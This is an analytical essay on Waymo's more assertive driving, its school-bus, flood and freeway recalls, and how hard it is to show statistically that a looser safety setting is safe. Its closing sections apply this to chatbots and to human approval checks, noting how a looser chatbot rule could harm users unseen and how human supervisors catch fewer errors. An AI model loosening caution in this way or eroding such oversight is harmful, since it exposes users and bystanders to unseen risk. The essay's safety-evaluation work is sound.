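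Google said in its monthly report that the software had detected the bus and predicted that it would give way. The test driver had also seen the bus and expected it to give way. Google accepted some responsibility, replayed thousands of variations of the crash in simulation, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to give way.

The new manoeuvre helped the drivers behind, but it also exposed the car to a hazard it had not faced in the middle of the lane. The manoeuvre's safety depended on a prediction of what a bus driver would do, which Google corrected only after a crash. Nine years later, another prediction about buses was wrong.

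### "Confidently assertive"

By June 2025 outsiders had noticed a broader change. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who was documenting the cars' behaviour, took the San Francisco Chronicle on a ride to observe it. According to SFist's summary of the Chronicle's article, the cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that assertive driving was more predictable because the cars did what other people on the road expected. He also said that Waymo's data, which SFist had not seen, showed the cars had become safer as a result.

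That December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) collected more examples. Two Waymos changed lanes together in a tunnel where the driver behind them had never seen anyone change lanes. One left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it, without waiting its turn, and changed lanes seconds later without signalling. Another accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front end. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and a Waymo in San Francisco killed a well-known neighbourhood cat.

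Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He gave a commercial reason, that this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", and a public one, that overly passive cars become disruptive. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, but said that road rules sometimes conflict. For instance, drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they also should not obstruct traffic, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as a person would. Waymo responded to a report that one car had rolled through a stop by saying that it designs its cars to stop fully.

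"Assertive" covers several things here. Passing a delivery truck is a new ability, and a car that checks properly for oncoming traffic can do it without much added danger. The U-turn was probably a plain error, since nobody would deliberately tune a car to ignore a no-U-turn sign. The start at the crosswalk is harder to classify. Suppose one pedestrian in 20,000 turns back after passing the front of the car. If the software can't identify these people in advance, starting early means accepting that risk every time. If it can identify nine in ten of them from a glance or a change of pace, it can start early for almost everyone else at a risk of about one in 200,000.

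These are also anecdotes, and people who have heard that the cars are becoming aggressive will notice more aggressive driving. But Margines's argument can be tested. If hesitant cars confuse the drivers around them, other vehicles should rear-end Waymos less often per mile on the same streets after the change.

### How a courtesy feature sent cars past school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped for such buses and then drove on. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a company reports a defect to the regulator. The fault developed in four steps:

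1. Waymo's software already included features to keep its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On their own, these had not caused the problem.
2. On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a new software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.
3. With the new method, a car yielding to a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle.
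4. It then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

Nobody seems to have decided that the cars should wait less for school buses, but it was still a loosening, because they drove on where they had earlier waited. An engineer reviewing the courtesy features would have found them unchanged, and one reviewing the new prediction method may well have found it better in general, but the combination was dangerous. An outsider who asks only whether Waymo improved the detector or raised the threshold would miss a third possibility, that a change meant to improve the system's judgement can make it worse in one situation.

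| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds too early |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations connected with the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rising rate of such cases and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
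| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Media reports of a case in Atlanta prompted the investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped, then steered around the front of the bus. It passed the extended crossing arm near children getting off, then drove down the other side of the bus past the stop arm. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street.

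Waymo reported no collisions and pointed out that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as they passed the buses. Those systems are a real protection, but they are the last one left once a car has driven past the stop arm, and they have very little time to react if a child steps out from behind a bus.

The fleet received twelve citations over those seven weeks while driving about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate is a poor measure of how the cars behave around stopped school buses, because hardly any of those miles were near one, and a car usually gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer sees it. The useful figure would be the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the car drove on, and the filing doesn't give it.

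The fix stops the software from putting clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus. This restores an obvious priority, and Waymo deserves some credit for finding the fault through its monitoring. But 38 days passed between the first known case and the decision to install the fix, and the cars kept running during that time, including when children were traveling to and from school.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause would have lost Waymo a few hours of business on school days in one city, which is little to give up while nobody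 yet knew whether the fix worked.

### After the fix

The update did not end the violations. Austin's school district had documented 19 by late November. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (TTNews) reports that five of those came after Waymo gave assurances on 5 November, though some of the cars may still have been waiting for the update. By 20 January the count had reached 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

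At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then asked Waymo's remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence as a preliminary finding. The car had behaved cautiously, so Waymo's November fix, which dealt with how the software ranked two goals, could not have prevented the worker's mistake.

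Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. Waymo can fairly point out that many people break this law, and its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers do so before deciding on the recall. The comparison helps a city decide whether it wants robotaxis, but it helps less in judging a software release. The question there is whether the cars got worse, and Waymo's own engineers had found that they did.

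On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

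The fact that most incidents came after the fix may be less serious than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year then passed before the query. If NHTSA had found 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second (invented numbers), the rate would have fallen from about 4.4 a week to 1.2. The fleet was also growing, so the improvement per car would have been larger. A fix that prevents about three quarters of incidents can still be inadequate when the fault is driving past children.

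Waymo's answer is encouraging but incomplete. Several months of school have passed since March, so a fault as common as last autumn's would probably have produced some citations. But a car gets cited only if someone sees it. In California, police could not cite a driverless car when Bindley wrote, although the law was about to change. Waymo has recordings of what its cars did, so it doesn't need to rely on citations.

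### Floods, cones and police officers

In April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The filing gives no reason for that design. Slowing may have been a deliberate compromise, since stopping in a fast lane in heavy rain is also dangerous, but a car that has lost traction in deep water can do little to avoid either danger.

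Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, and recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) accepted this as an interim remedy and told Waymo it still had to describe a final one. Narrowing the conditions in which a car may operate is a blunt way to restore caution, but it works immediately, even if no one understands the fault yet.

The freeway problems came after Waymo widened those conditions. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, after years of testing. Passengers had complained before then that its cars took longer than an ordinary taxi to cross San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

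On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began updating them on 16 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, four days before the last vehicles received the update.

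The problem recurred in autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymos were involved in eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them.

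California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove the cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before the department lifts the restriction. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with 13 entries into construction zones in spring and 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn.

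On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The second concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

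### Which failures involved a trade of caution for progress?

Even read alongside Ludwick's remark, the documents don't show that Waymo's more assertive driving led to these events. None of the documents mentions the assertive tuning, and they describe several different kinds of mistake.

| Event | What the documents report | Caution traded for progress? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The software ranked clearing the way above staying stopped | Yes, though apparently by accident |
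| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave a stopped car the wrong answer | No, the human check failed |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The car detected the water, slowed and drove on | Perhaps; the filing gives no reason |
| Phoenix construction zones, April 2026 | The cars did not recognise closure signs | No, recognition failed on a newly opened type of road |
| Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | The software ranked other hazards higher, missed the zone, or both | Not clearly; it may have traded one hazard for another |
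| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | No published cause | Unknown |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | No published cause | Unknown |
| Officer directing traffic | The car lost sight of the officer | Probably not; it looks like a recognition failure |

The school-bus fault comes closest to what critics of assertive driving fear, because the cars gave up a legally required stop to keep traffic moving. But they were making way for other people's traffic, and according to the filing, the cause was a change in prediction. A company that values smooth traffic may be more likely to write a rule against impeding others and less likely to ask when that rule shouldn't apply, though this is a guess about Waymo's priorities.

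Assertive driving may also have contributed to the traffic break incident. Passing slow vehicles is normally correct on a freeway, but a car tuned to do it promptly would cause more trouble when the slow vehicles are police holding traffic back. Hogan's simpler explanation, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, is that driving is partly social and the software can't always interpret improvised instructions. A more cautious car might have stayed behind the officers without interpreting their instructions any better. Caution can hide poor recognition in this way, so a firm that makes its cars more assertive should expect to uncover some existing mistakes.

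### Waymo's crash record

Waymo usually answers criticism with its crash record, which is very good. In December 2025 it reported that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, and that they had driven 100 million miles without a driver. By November 2026, according to Potter, it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause any injury.

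A study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, contains the fullest description of the method behind such figures. It covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The researchers calculated human crash rates for the same cities from police reports and mileage estimates. They raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They excluded freeways and counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. They found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

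Critics can object that Waymo's employees chose the adjustments, and that the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed these objections in a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims come from people outside the company and mostly concern crashes for which its cars may be at fault. The study found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The advantage was almost as large when the comparison was with people driving recent models with modern safety equipment. Waymo staff also co-wrote this study, but an insurer has good reason to want accurate estimates of risk.

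Because two different kinds of data agree, it is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars are considerably safer overall than human drivers on city streets. But the studies provide little evidence about the assertive tuning, because both end before the changes people noticed in 2025. Neither study covers freeways.

The newer headline figures include the assertive period, mixed with the earlier miles. If the 95 percent figure covers three times as many miles as the 91 percent figure, then the cars had 9 percent of the human crash rate over the first third of those miles, 5 percent over the whole, and so about 3 percent over the rest. That would be hard to reconcile with a general loosening that made the cars much more dangerous. But serious crashes are so rare in this fleet that a handful more or fewer would change the result. Waymo also entered new cities in the same period, which may have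 changed the comparison.

### How a good average can hide a local failure

Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over the distance that Waymo's fleet drives, one of them near a stopped school bus. At 82 percent fewer, Waymo has 18 crashes, of which 0.18 happen near school buses. If its cars became three times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses and nothing else changed, they would have 3 crashes there and about 17.8 elsewhere, or 20.8 in total. The overall reduction would fall from 82 percent to 79 percent, which most people would still call an excellent record.

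Safety can erode in one situation while the average stays good, and the rarer the situation, the less it affects the average. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That may be true, but we can learn almost nothing from it about a fault that had affected the cars around school buses for two months without causing a crash.

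The average does matter to a city deciding whether to ban Waymo over the school buses, because more people would probably be hurt if its passengers went back to human drivers. But that doesn't justify the company letting one group's risk rise because another's has fallen. A child getting off a bus gains little from fewer collisions at junctions downtown, and Waymo could have protected both groups with a short software fix to make its cars wait.

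Fleet errors can also cluster, because every car running the same release may misread the same cones, while human drivers make errors more or less independently. Seven Waymos drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day in May, and five entered construction zones in Phoenix on a single day in April. A fleet can therefore have a low average error rate per mile and still pose quite a high risk to one road crew on one night. A larger fleet makes this worse, and Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars.

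Driving can also be judged by measures other than crashes, such as speed. NHTSA (2026) is investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. One such crash is weak evidence of whether the car drove too fast for a school street. The speeds at which Waymos pass schools at drop-off time, before and after each release, would be much stronger evidence.

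### What Waymo would have to publish

To show that its cars got better at telling when it is safe to go, Waymo would need to report how often they made each kind of error in particular situations, before and after a change. At the crosswalk, one error is waiting after the pedestrian is safely clear, and the other is setting off and then having to brake because the pedestrian slowed or turned back. Fewer needless waits would suggest better judgement only if sudden braking did not become more common.

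The figures should be given per encounter, because per-mile rates obscure rare failures. A school district could evaluate a claim such as "The car stayed stopped in 9,990 of 10,000 encounters with an active school bus" and compare it with the figure for the next release. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers noticed an increased rate of failures in these encounters, so the company evidently tracks something close to this already. The figures should also include remote staff's answers, because a car that asks for help at the right moment still passes the bus if the answer is wrong.

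Waymo could run both versions of the software on the same recorded scenes, which keeps the comparison fair and lets engineers test rare hazards as often as they like. This works well for cones and floodwater but less well for assertiveness, because people respond to how a car moves. A driver who waved the old car through may have to brake for the new one, and a recording of the encounter with the old car can't show that.

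A randomized trial on the road would avoid this problem. Waymo could give the new release to a random half of its cars in a city and compare the two halves over the same weeks. It already installs updates in stages. During the school-bus fix, both versions were on the road for 12 days, so a randomized comparison would have required little more than assigning the cars at random and deciding to publish the results. Crashes would be too rare to show much in 12 days, but Waymo could also compare hard braking, near misses and traffic violations, which happen more often.

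Someone outside Waymo should be able to check the definitions, because "near miss" and "needless stop" can both be defined in ways that favor the company. Waymo has reasons to resist, since detailed figures would help its competitors and lawyers would quote the worst of them in court. It could address much of this concern by giving the full data to a regulator or an independent research group and publishing only rates. Until someone outside Waymo has seen such figures, Margines's claim that assertiveness made the cars safer remains plausible but unproven.

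## How much use it takes to show that a looser setting is safe

A looser setting's effect on complaints would show up much sooner than its effect on serious crashes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts Waymo's driverless rides in California at about 357,000 a week in September 2026. If one rider in 1,000 complained about hesitation, Waymo could confirm a drop of a third after running each setting for two or three days. Even if Waymo published every crash by software version, it would take decades to find out whether the same change had made serious crashes 50% more common.

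### What a clean record shows

Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a serious crash. If such crashes happen independently and at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. Any rate above 3/N would therefore have produced at least one crash more than 95 percent of the time, so statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3/N, a result they call the rule of three.

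Waymo reports no crashes involving serious injury or death in three of its areas through June 2026, and lists a 100 percent reduction compared with human drivers for each area. The rule of three gives very different upper limits on the crash rate for the three areas.

| Area | Driverless miles | Highest rate consistent with no serious crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
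| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than people do, but the one in Atlanta isn't strong evidence on its own. Cars that had serious crashes as often as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of a clean record there.

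In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles.

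The 275 million miles are enough only if the cars have no fatal crashes. If they do have some but are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with a four in five chance of detecting the difference (80 percent power) takes about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same hundred cars. If they are only 5 percent safer, it takes 215 billion miles.

Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its current pace it drives 275 million in about 16 months. Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Its total also includes every version of its software, but someone judging a loosening needs to know about one version.

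### Comparing the old setting with the new

Comparing two settings is harder than comparing one fleet with a known human rate, because chance affects both counts. To work out how many crashes it would take to detect a 50 percent rise, we might use a test with a 5 percent chance of reporting a change in either direction when there was none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

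The square root of a crash count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, however large the count is, so the difference between two such roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To meet both requirements, the expected difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. If the old setting produces m crashes and the new one 1.5m over the same distance, then

√(1.5m) − √m = 2.80 × 0.71,

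which gives an m of about 78. The firm therefore needs about 78 crashes under the old setting and 117 under the new one.

At a rate of 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet would have to drive 3.9 billion miles to record 78 crashes. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, recording that many crashes for each setting would take about 37 years.

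Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026. But its published percentages imply only about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.011 per million, so the distance needed rises to about 7 billion miles. Driving that far would still take 34 years, because the lower crash rate offsets nearly all the benefit of the extra driving. Kalra and Paddock predicted that safer vehicles would be harder to assess.

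The table gives the wait for other events at 4 million miles a week. The complaint rate is invented, and the other rates come from Waymo's figures.

| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed with each setting | Time needed with each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about hesitation | 100 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 116 million | 7 months |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 0.32 | 240 million | 14 months |
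| Injury to a pedestrian | 0.026 | 3 billion | 14 years |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 7 billion | 34 years |

A firm can thus learn within about a year whether needless braking is getting more people hit from behind, but it needs more than a decade to learn whether looser braking is injuring more pedestrians. Both harms are real, but the evidence that favours loosening arrives first.

These waits are rough estimates. Three crashes are so few that the true rate could be nearly three times the observed rate, or only a fifth of it. A firm that knew its old rate exactly would need only about half as many miles with the new setting. Large increases also show up much sooner. If serious crashes became ten times as common, Waymo would have one about every two weeks instead of every 23 weeks, and its engineers would surely notice within a couple of months.

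A bigger fleet shortens the wait for evidence. Waymo plans to expand five-fold to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). If its mileage grew in proportion, 34 years would become about seven. But detecting a 50 percent increase from crash counts would still take 117 serious crashes with the new setting, 39 more than the old one would have caused over the same distance.

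This is consistent with the finding that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. By the formula above, detecting a gap that wide would take about 5 million miles, or little more than a week of current driving. Detecting a 50 percent rise from 1.28 would take about 15 weeks with each setting, and a 10 percent rise about six years.

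### When the software keeps changing

Waymo's totals through March and through June 2026 suggest that its cars had no serious crashes in the 50.7 million miles they drove between those dates. The chance of that was about 50 percent at the earlier crash rate, and it would still have been about 25 percent if the cars had become twice as dangerous. Crashes with any injury per mile fell by roughly a quarter in the same three months, but even that drop could easily be due to chance.

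A single release may not last a quarter. Suppose one covers 24 million miles in six weeks with no serious crashes. By the rule of three, its rate is below 0.125 per million miles. That limit is well below the human rate of 0.21, but it is 11 times Waymo's existing rate. The six weeks would show that the release drives more safely than people, but not whether it is several times as dangerous as the release it replaced. The firm could truthfully say that it "found no significant increase in serious crashes" for almost any setting it tried, so an approver should ask how large an increase the test could have missed.

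Waymo acknowledges that dividing its miles into smaller portions weakens the analysis, and says it relies on a separate safety review to approve each new release. This is reasonable, since most of the software carries over from one release to the next, and so does much of the evidence. Earlier evidence no longer applies only where an update changes the vehicle's behaviour, but engineers don't always know what an update has changed, as the school-bus fault showed.

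In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among system-safety specialists, a safety researcher raises a related objection, that the RAND calculation considers only the miles a car has driven, although nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The researcher and several colleagues therefore calculate how much the miles driven add to that confidence, and have extended the method to cover changes in the car or its use. They still find strong safety claims hard to prove.

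Suppose, for example, that engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new release has tripled the rate of serious crashes, and otherwise expect no change. Six weeks without a serious crash should lower that estimate to about 6 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent should end at about 37 percent. The crash-free weeks change both estimates a little, but most of the difference between them comes from what each person believed before the release, so the tests behind those beliefs deserve more scrutiny than the crash-free weeks.

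### Events that come before crashes

Firms can get answers faster by tracking precursors, events such as hard braking and near misses that happen far more often than crashes and seem to have similar causes. If a fleet's cars brake hard 50 times per million miles, the firm can detect a 50 percent rise in less than three days. But a precursor is useful only if its rate rises and falls with the rate of harm when the setting changes, and a correlation among ordinary drivers doesn't establish that.

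Waymo's figures show that a ratio taken from human drivers can mispredict how many serious crashes autonomous cars will have. Among human drivers in Waymo's five areas, serious crashes make up between 3.4 percent (Atlanta) and 6 percent (Los Angeles) of all injury crashes. That range is narrow enough to give a fair estimate of a city's serious crashes from its injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, so the overall human ratio predicts about ten serious ones. They had about three, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The human figures include an estimate of unreported injuries, and without it the prediction would be even further off.

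The error happens to favour Waymo, but it may not after the next change. A car that brakes later for pedestrians might have only a few more crashes, most of them severe.

Hard braking is an especially poor precursor for judging a loosening, because the loosening directly changes how often the car brakes hard. In 1,000 close encounters with pedestrians, the old software might brake hard in 100 and hit one person, while the new software might brake hard in 40 and hit three. An analyst who counted hard braking as a sign of danger would report a 60 percent improvement, even though collisions had tripled. Uber's car in Tempe never braked hard before it hit Elaine Herzberg, so a count of hard braking would not have included that crash either.

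A better precursor measures how close the car came to hitting someone, whether or not it reacted. Traffic engineers often use time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 10 metres per second has two seconds left. Engineers can calculate this afterwards from the recorded sensor data, preferably with different software from the car's own, because software that failed to recognise a person on the road may fail again on the recording. This measure can also give false alarms, since a car may pass close to people while fully in control.

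A firm can check a precursor against its own history by asking whether past releases with more near misses also had more injuries. But at Waymo's current rate, a six-week release has only about 16 injury crashes, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about a quarter. The check therefore needs many releases to be informative, and even then it only tests whether near misses track injuries in general, most of which are minor.

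### Simulation, matched routes and pooled data

Simulation lets developers test a system on rare hazards without waiting for them to occur. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

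The results are relevant to familiar dangers such as speeding and inattention, but a collection of human crashes contains only mistakes that humans make. It would not have included a car passing a stopped school bus because of a fault in a courtesy feature. Engineers can add that scene now only because it has already happened on the road.

Replaying the same recorded scenes through the old and new software makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old version hits something in 12 of 10,000 scenes and the new version in 18. If these were separate sets of scenes, chance could easily explain the difference. But if the new version fails in the same 12 scenes and in six others, all six scenes where the results differ favor the old version. If the two versions were equally good, all six would favor the same version about 3 percent of the time.

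The comparison still depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator gets one scene in 1,000 wrong, it makes ten errors in 10,000 scenes, which is more than the difference of six that the engineers are trying to measure. Errors that affect both versions equally cancel out, but errors in how simulated people respond to an assertive car don't, because only one version is assertive. A firm can test its simulator by comparing the injury crashes it predicts for a past release with those that happened, though the firm will rarely have enough serious crashes to test the predictions that matter most.

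Running both versions on matched routes at the same times of day removes a different error, the one caused by changes in where and when the fleet drives. The human injury rate is 6.7 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a fleet with those rates moved from an equal split between the cities to 60 percent in Phoenix, its overall rate would fall by 11 percent even if its driving didn't improve. Matching prevents a firm from crediting that fall to its new software, but it doesn't increase the number of crashes available for the comparison.

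Firms can get more data by pooling their records. Waymo points out that researchers often group several manufacturers together to study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. This works when the manufacturers have installed roughly the same system. Robotaxi firms could do the same to learn whether, say, setting off before a pedestrian has reached the kerb causes injuries. They would have to define the manoeuvre in the same way and share the dates of their software changes, which competitors may resist. The pooled result could also hide one firm whose version was much worse than the rest.

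### Chatbots: plenty of use, little sight of the harm

A popular chatbot accumulates use far faster than any fleet of cars. Suppose one holds 100 million conversations a day, and a looser rule on medical questions leads to serious harm in one in 10 million of them. Ten people a day would be seriously harmed, so 78 cases would accumulate in about eight days.

However, the firm doesn't see these cases, because the harm happens after the conversation ends. If it learns of one case in 1,000, it hears of one every 100 days and takes 21 years to learn of 78. More users would shorten that time, and so would a better way of finding out what happened to existing users.

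A robotaxi records its own collisions, and federal rules require the operator to report them. Even so, when news coverage revealed a single school-bus violation, NHTSA inferred from the fleet's mileage that its cars had very probably committed the same violation before. The same inference applies when a lawsuit or news story reveals one harmful chatbot conversation, but there could be ten or 10,000 unseen cases, depending on how often such cases come to light.

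That share also changes. If press coverage makes grieving families twice as likely to check a relative's phone, known cases will double without any increase in harm. Giving the looser rule to a random half of users would solve this problem, since the coverage would affect both halves alike. Chatbot firms can easily run such experiments and get quick answers about user satisfaction, but with one known case every 100 days, they would learn almost nothing about rare harm.

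The firm can also review conversations directly. If reviewers read 3,000 at random and find no dangerous answers, the rule of three puts the rate below one in 1,000, which still allows 100,000 dangerous answers a day. They would have to read 30 million conversations to lower that limit to one in 10 million. Only software can read that many, and any dangerous answers it misses limit what the firm learns. Automated screening can help a firm estimate how many users are in distress, as OpenAI has done. It is much less able to show what those users do next, because someone who acts on a dangerous answer may leave the same transcript as someone who ignores it.

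## Whether the remaining safeguard works: Tesla drivers and approval prompts for software agents

Few firms will wait decades for crash counts to settle whether a looser setting is safe, so they often point to a person who can still step in. A Tesla driver can brake, and a programmer can refuse an agent's request to run a command. Uber's lone operator in Tempe was a safeguard of the same kind. The protection such a person gives depends on how many of the system's errors they catch in time. If the system makes E errors and the person catches a share c of them, the number that get through is

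E × (1 − c).

Suppose a driver-assistance system makes ten dangerous errors per 100,000 miles and drivers catch 95 percent of them, so 0.5 get through. An update cuts the errors to two, but drivers who rarely have to correct anything become less watchful and catch only 60 percent. Now 0.8 get through, which is 60 percent more than before the update. A firm can also loosen the driving and the supervision together, which risks both raising the error rate (E) and lowering the share of errors that drivers catch (c).

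### Tesla's assertive profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) package steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car. Some owners use it for 95 percent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Drivers can choose a profile that sets how assertively the car drives. In the early test version, FSD Beta, cars set to Assertive followed other vehicles more closely and changed lanes more often than cars set to Chill.

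The profile settings also controlled a "rolling stop" function, which Tesla introduced in October 2020. It let the car drive at up to 5.6 mph, without stopping, through a junction where every road had a stop sign. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the car did this only if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

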